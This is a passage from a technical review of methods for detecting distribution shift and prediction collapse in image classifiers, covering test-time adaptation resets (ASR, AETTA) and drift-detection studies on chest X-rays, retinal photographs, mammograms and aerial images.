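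Matching entropy removes the incentive to become ever more confident, but it does not directly penalise predictions that gather in one class. A classifier that labels every vehicle "truck" could still have a normal distribution of entropies. POEM can also misidentify label shift as a change in the images themselves, and Bar and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor might then adapt unnecessarily. They suggest, among other remedies, reweighting the normal entropies to match the new class shares, but note that these shares are hard to estimate when the images have also changed.

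### Resetting when predictions concentrate

Lim and colleagues instead use the spread of predictions to decide when to reset. Their method, ASR, averages the logits over a batch, applies softmax to the average, and takes the negative entropy of the result. Adding ln K turns this into a KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so it is closely related to batch KL. ASR resets the network when the negative entropy exceeds its running average, which starts high to prevent resets before enough data has arrived. It restores only the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the excess is larger.

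Averaging logits instead of softmax vectors gives more weight to confident predictions. Suppose three images have the logits (6, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The KL from uniform is 0.321 if the logits are averaged before the softmax, but 0.042 if the softmax vectors are averaged. The choice mattered greatly in ASR, where accuracy on a CCC-Hard stream was only 0.69% with averaged softmax vectors. Standard batch KL, which averages softmax vectors, may therefore rise too late to reveal a developing collapse if a few confident predictions drive it.

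On CCC, ASR improved on fixed resets most clearly where adaptation was hardest. Combined with ROID, a method that blends the adapted weights with the original ones, it had these accuracies:

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Part of the gain came from other changes, including the partial resets and a penalty that helps recover useful weights. When Lim and colleagues kept those changes but reset every 20,000 steps, average accuracy over the three levels fell from 38.3% to 35.9%. This supports using the predictions to decide when to reset, although resetting every 1,000 steps would have been a fairer comparison with RDumb. When they varied how long each corruption lasted on CCC-Hard, RDumb's resets reduced ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to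 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

Predictions also become concentrated when some classes are naturally more common than others. ASR allows for this because its running average rises with the usual concentration, and it kept its advantage over RDumb on streams with uneven labels. However, a gradual enough collapse would also raise the running average, a weakness shared by the adjustment in RDumb++.

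### Combining disagreement with the spread of predictions

AETTA, the method of Lee and colleagues, estimates the accuracy of an adapting network from two signals. It runs each image several times with random parts of the network switched off and records how often the predicted label changes. This disagreement approximates the error rate if confidence is reliable, but a collapsed network can be confidently wrong in every run. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by

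(ln K / H(m))³

where m is the average softmax vector over the batch and the repeated runs. If H(m) falls to half its maximum, the estimated error rate is eight times the disagreement. On continually corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the estimates for Tent were off by 5.9 points on average, a tenth of the error of average confidence.

Lee and colleagues then reset the classifier when its estimated accuracy declined over recent batches or fell below a fixed level such as 20%. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods. Resetting when average entropy fell below a fixed threshold raised it by only 3.7 points. The entropy rule raised Tent's accuracy by 24.1 points but had no effect on four of the other methods, because the threshold did not suit them. Resetting whenever the corruption changed, which requires knowing the schedule in advance, raised average accuracy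 by 8.7 points. Knowing when accuracy is falling can thus be more useful for an adapting classifier than knowing when the images have changed.

AETTA's resets raised EATA's accuracy by 48.6 points but lowered that of three already stable methods by 5 to 6 points. The correction for uneven predictions assumes that the classes are about equally common. At the clinic with 80% healthy patients, 5% pneumonia and 15% other, it would multiply the disagreement of a perfect, fully confident classifier by 5.8, so a disagreement of 3% would become an estimated error rate of 17%.

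Resets also cannot improve the original network. On CCC-Hard, the unadapted ResNet-50 classifies 1.5% of images correctly, and even the best methods misclassify most images. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2025) therefore proposes running a risk monitor alongside the adapting model to detect when its performance has fallen so far that the operator should take it offline and retrain it.

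## Monitoring studies on medical and aerial images

Hospitals store years of scans, so researchers can run scans from a period of real change through a classifier or rearrange old scans to simulate one. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, divides output-based detectors into those that compare full softmax vectors and those that track one number per image, such as entropy or confidence. Most of the studies below used full output vectors or features (activations inside a network), so they are only indirect evidence about mean entropy and batch KL.

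### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken by a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. Their classifier gives a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One X-ray can show several findings, so these probabilities, unlike softmax outputs, need not sum to 1.

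They built three detectors. One uses the 14 outputs, and another uses 512 features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an X-ray and reconstruct it. The third combines the outputs and features into one vector. All three use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, which compares how similar images are within each sample and across the two samples.

To monitor changes during the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The combined detector raised delayed alarms after the first wave began and after it ended. The researchers show only the combined detector for this period, so it is unclear whether outputs or features were more useful.

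The classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a finding above those without it, hardly changed. This does not rule out harm, because AUROC does not reflect calibration or the choice of decision threshold, and an average over many findings can hide a loss on one of them. When the researchers varied the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings changed more.

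They also simulated shifts in samples of 4,000 images by replacing 5% to 50% of each sample with images from one patient group. The combined detector was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone, but only slightly more sensitive than the output detector. It detected an increase in patients aged 18 to 35 when 5% of the sample was replaced, but an increase in patients over 65 only at 30%.

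Kore and colleagues do not explain this sixfold difference, but part of it is arithmetic. If extra members of a group with share s replace a fraction w of the sample, the group's share rises by w(1 − s). Young adults made up 6% of patients and those over 65 made up 62%, so a 5% replacement raises the young group's share by 4.7 percentage points but the older group's by only 1.9. This does not explain why the detector found extra inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than extra outpatients (19%).

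Sample size mattered as much as the kind of shift. With 4,000 images, the combined detector detected an increase in male patients when 40% of the images were replaced, but with 500 images its p-value never fell below 0.1. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

### Subgroups in retinal photographs

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared three detectors on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. Their classifier grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-level scale with 87% accuracy. They simulated shifts by restricting the new data to one subgroup.

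Only some of these shifts were harmful. Accuracy was 84% both on photographs of merely adequate quality and on patients with other eye diseases, but 88% on women. Sensitivity to retinopathy serious enough for a referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

The output detector applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each softmax entry, as in *Failing Loudly*. A second detector trained a domain classifier, a network that tells old photographs from new ones. A third applied the MMD test to features learned for that purpose. All had a false alarm rate of about 5%.

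The domain classifier performed best overall. These are its detection rates after training on 1,000 images:

| Images in batch | Lower image quality | Other eye diseases | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 36% | 6% |
| 50 | 47% | 97% | 4% |
| 100 | 81% | 100% | 8% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The output test matched the domain classifier on other eye diseases, with perfect detection from 100 images. Koch and colleagues find it plausible that these diseases changed the image classifier's predictions, which would explain the result. The output test was less sensitive to most other shifts, and its detection rate fell faster when the change in image quality was weaker. It also missed a shift to only Latin American patients, who already made up 70% of the data. The domain classifier detected that shift almost perfectly after training on 2,000 images.

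Only the domain classifier detected the restriction to women, with a detection rate of 79% after training on 30,000 images. Missing this shift does little harm, since the image classifier is about as accurate on women as on everyone, but failing to detect a fall in image quality is more serious. The domain classifier must be trained on a set of new photographs before it can test any others, whereas the output test can start at once. Koch and colleagues did not test a combination of the two.

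### Separating prevalence from image acquisition

A rise in disease and a new scanner can change a classifier's outputs in the same way but require different responses. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Their output detector was again the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on softmax entries. Their feature detector applied the MMD test to features from several networks, including some trained on images without labels.

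The output and feature detectors found different shifts. The output detector was clearly better at detecting changes in how common a disease was. With 1,000 images, feature detectors found fewer than half of these shifts on average. The output detector found less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, while detectors using features from networks trained without labels found 85% with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. With 250 mammography examinations of four images each, the output detector found 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, and detectors using features from trained networks found at least 80%.

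Roschewitz and colleagues compared an output detector and a feature detector with "Duo", which runs both tests and applies the Bonferroni correction to all their p-values. With 1,000 images, Duo detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time, while each test alone failed on at least one kind. False alarm rates stayed near 5%, except on mammograms, where those of the output detector and Duo were slightly higher. This is good evidence for combining outputs with features, but not for combining entropy with KL divergence, since both of those are computed from the outputs.

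The poor detection of shifts in patient sex from the classifier's outputs limits what either measure could have achieved. The pneumonia classifier has two classes, so each output reduces to one probability. If the cumulative curves of this probability before and after the shift differ by at most g, the average probability differs by at most g and mean entropy by at most 2g ln 2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures this gap, almost never detected one, so g was probably small. A test of a single average might still have detected a small change.

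Kore and colleagues found that the classifier's outputs alone detected shift nearly as well as outputs and features combined, even when the change was in patients' age or sex. The two studies may disagree because Kore's classifier has 14 outputs, which give a change more places to appear, and because Kore's features came from an autoencoder. Changing the share of older patients or inpatients may also have changed the mix of findings, since these groups probably have different illnesses from other patients.

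To identify the kind of shift, Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new class proportions from the outputs and resample the reference images to match. If the features then agree, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If the features still differ, the images have changed, and they compare the outputs again. If resampling removed a difference in the outputs, they report a change in both prevalence and images. This resembles the reweighting check that Lipton and colleagues proposed for label shift.

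The method identified 95% of prevalence shifts with 1,000 images, 89% of acquisition shifts with 500 and 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000. However, it would misread the shift if a clinic's new scanner made healthy patients look as if they had pneumonia. The estimated share of pneumonia would rise, and resampling would make the outputs agree. Because the features would still differ, the method would report that both prevalence and the images had changed, when only the images had. The mammography shifts are a poor test of this case because they often left the outputs almost unchanged. The study also does not report how much accuracy fell, so it cannot show which shifts were harmful.

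### Features can change without the outputs

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, examined why feature alarms and harm differ. They applied 30 controlled changes, such as blur, noise and rotation, to chest X-rays and ran two existing classifiers on them. In windows of 200 images, a feature monitor raised an alarm on 97% of the shifts, and a monitor of five logits on 52%. Both monitors had false alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unshifted images.

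They also changed the 1,024 activations before the final layer only in directions that don't affect this layer's output. For example, if a logit depends on the sum of two activations, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 leaves the logit unchanged. The feature monitor detected all six such changes, and the logit monitor detected none. The outputs differed by less than 10⁻¹³, so these feature alarms could not indicate any harm to the predictions.

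A feature monitor can also miss changes that an output monitor detects. In two further networks, the researchers made the smallest change to the activations that would raise all five logits by 0.5 or 1.0. The logit monitor detected all four changes, and the feature monitor detected none.

Badea and colleagues then used each signal to predict the rise in Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and the true labels. The best signal was how far the average predicted probabilities had moved from the reference. Its average error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average rise seen in other shifts. Like batch KL, this signal compares averaged predictions with a reference.

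The signal did much worse at predicting a loss of AUROC, with an error 1.63 times the baseline's, while a feature measure's error was 0.57 times the baseline's. The signal's better result on the Brier score is partly unsurprising, because that score uses the same probabilities. The study does not test entropy by itself, only as one input to a separate error predictor, which explained at most 8% of the variation in errors between images. Both original classifiers also had an AUROC below the researchers' minimum of 0.75.

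### Aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz trained three networks on RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs, and tested them on two others, AID and UCMerced. For each pair of collections they kept only classes that both contain, so no unseen classes appear. Accuracy fell in every case:

| Network | RESISC45 to AID | RESISC45 to UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% to 88.2% | 98.2% to 84.4% |
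| ResNet-50 | 97.7% to 91.0% | 98.4% to 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% to 93.3% | 98.8% to 91.5% |

The window tests compared features from just before the final layer, not predicted class distributions. They included the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For ResNet-18 on UCMerced, detection generally improved as windows grew from 16 to 64 images. The Cramér-von Mises test, which sums squared differences between cumulative distributions, was already reliable at 16 images, while the Hellinger distance needed more. The evaluation counted alarms only on shifted windows, so it did not measure false alarm rates.

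On single photographs, the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.724. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, had an AUROC of 0.773 but took 3.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.25 for the confidence score. Almansour and Tonguz call the single-image results modest and the window tests more effective, but they did not test the confidence score on windows.

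Much of the gap between the two groups of methods may come from the number of images. If confidence scores were normally distributed with equal spread on both collections, an AUROC of 0.724 would mean that their averages differ by 0.84 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of 16 independent images would raise this difference to 3.4 standard errors, giving a detection rate of about 96% at a 5% false alarm rate. This is only a rough estimate because real confidence scores are skewed. Switching collections also mixes several kinds of shift, so the results do not show which one a detector found.

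### Entropy alongside features

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* combines mean entropy with an MMD test on features and, when delayed labels arrive, the change in how well confidence matches accuracy. Its monitor uses these signals to estimate whether the current shift is a covariate shift, a concept shift or a change in one subgroup. It has no category for label shift and does not track the predicted class distribution.

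The tests included Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. The complete system was safer than alternatives such as adapting continuously or retraining on a schedule. However, it also requests labels for a random sample of recent images and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. The reported ablation removes this check but keeps the entropy signal, so the experiment does not show how much entropy contributed.

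### What monitoring software computes

DataEval includes a ready-made test that compares entropy distributions. The documentation recommends it when labels are late or missing and the operator wants to ignore shifts that do not affect the model, such as changes in irrelevant background pixels. It also recommends the test for concept drift, but entropy cannot reveal a change in the correct labels if the images stay the same.

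The DataEval tutorial *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* uses entropy to monitor an object detector, a network that finds and labels several objects in an image. It divides the entropy of each detection by its maximum possible value and compares the resulting distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which for one-dimensional data is the area between the cumulative distribution curves. This distance increases whether entropy rises or falls, so the test can also detect a model that has become too confident.

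The tutorial takes three random sets of 200 everyday photographs and uses the distance between the first two as a baseline. The third set scores 0.20 times the baseline, and drone photographs of open water score 3.43 times the baseline, which triggers an alarm. However, the baseline depends on a single random split. If the score is a simple ratio of distances, swapping the second and third sets would give ordinary photographs a score of 1/0.20, or 5, which is higher than the 3.43 that triggered the alarm. A baseline from many random splits would be safer.

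In *Detecting shifts in your data*, Mejia and Gornet of IQT Labs describe a method that tracks only a classifier's predicted labels. It keeps a running tally of how often the classifier predicts each class and computes a score that rises as the tally moves away from the expected distribution. The score therefore serves a similar purpose to KL divergence computed from a batch's label counts. Mejia and Gornet tested the method on MNIST digits after removing various shares of the zeros, and measured how often it raised an alarm within 1,000 images. They say it is far from the state of the art.

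In that test, the shift was present from the first image. A tally that never discards old predictions would be slow to detect a later shift. Suppose a perfect classifier processes 10,000 balanced digits, and then all zeros disappear for the next 1,000. The KL divergence of the whole tally from the expected distribution is 0.0005, below the 5% threshold of about 0.0008 for 11,000 images. For the last 1,000 images alone, the divergence is 0.105, far above the threshold of 0.0085 for that sample size.

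Pooling images from several hospitals can hide a shift at one of them. If the predicted share of pneumonia rises from 5% to 25% at one of five equally large hospitals, batch KL is 0.225 at that hospital but only 0.014 in the pooled data. The pooled batch has five times as many images, but this does not make up for a KL 16 times smaller. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated several sites that each compare their own outputs with a reference. All the site-level schemes beat a pooled monitor, by 1.4% to 10.3% in F1, a score that combines missed shifts and false alarms.

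### What field data cannot show

The date and cause of a real shift are often unknown. Researchers need a known start date to measure detection delay, and periods known to be normal to measure the false alarm rate. COVID-19 is unusual because hospital admissions show roughly when the wave began. But new lung patterns appeared while patients with other illnesses stayed away, so researchers cannot tell from an alarm alone which change caused it.

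One real shift in an archive is also weak evidence of how often a detector works, since a detector that finds only half of all such shifts has an even chance of finding that one. Researchers can rearrange scans to create hundreds of shifts with known starting points, but only in attributes that the hospital recorded, such as age or scanner. Other attributes can change at the same time. For example, Kore and colleagues note that selecting patients with pneumonia may also select more patients with lung opacity.

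Even with labels, a hospital may not be able to tell whether accuracy fell. Kore and colleagues used software to extract labels from radiology reports, and a shift could also affect that software. A small hand-labelled sample can also miss a drop in accuracy if its composition stays fixed while the patient mix changes. Suppose a classifier is right on 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital labels 90 men and 10 women every month. The measured accuracy stays at about 91% even if women come to make up 90% of patients and true accuracy falls to 81%.

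Koch and colleagues recommend testing detectors on shifts that a manufacturer has already encountered, before using them in live monitoring. If the manufacturer also recorded when each shift began and what caused it, these tests could show how quickly a detector responds and whether it identifies the right kind of change.
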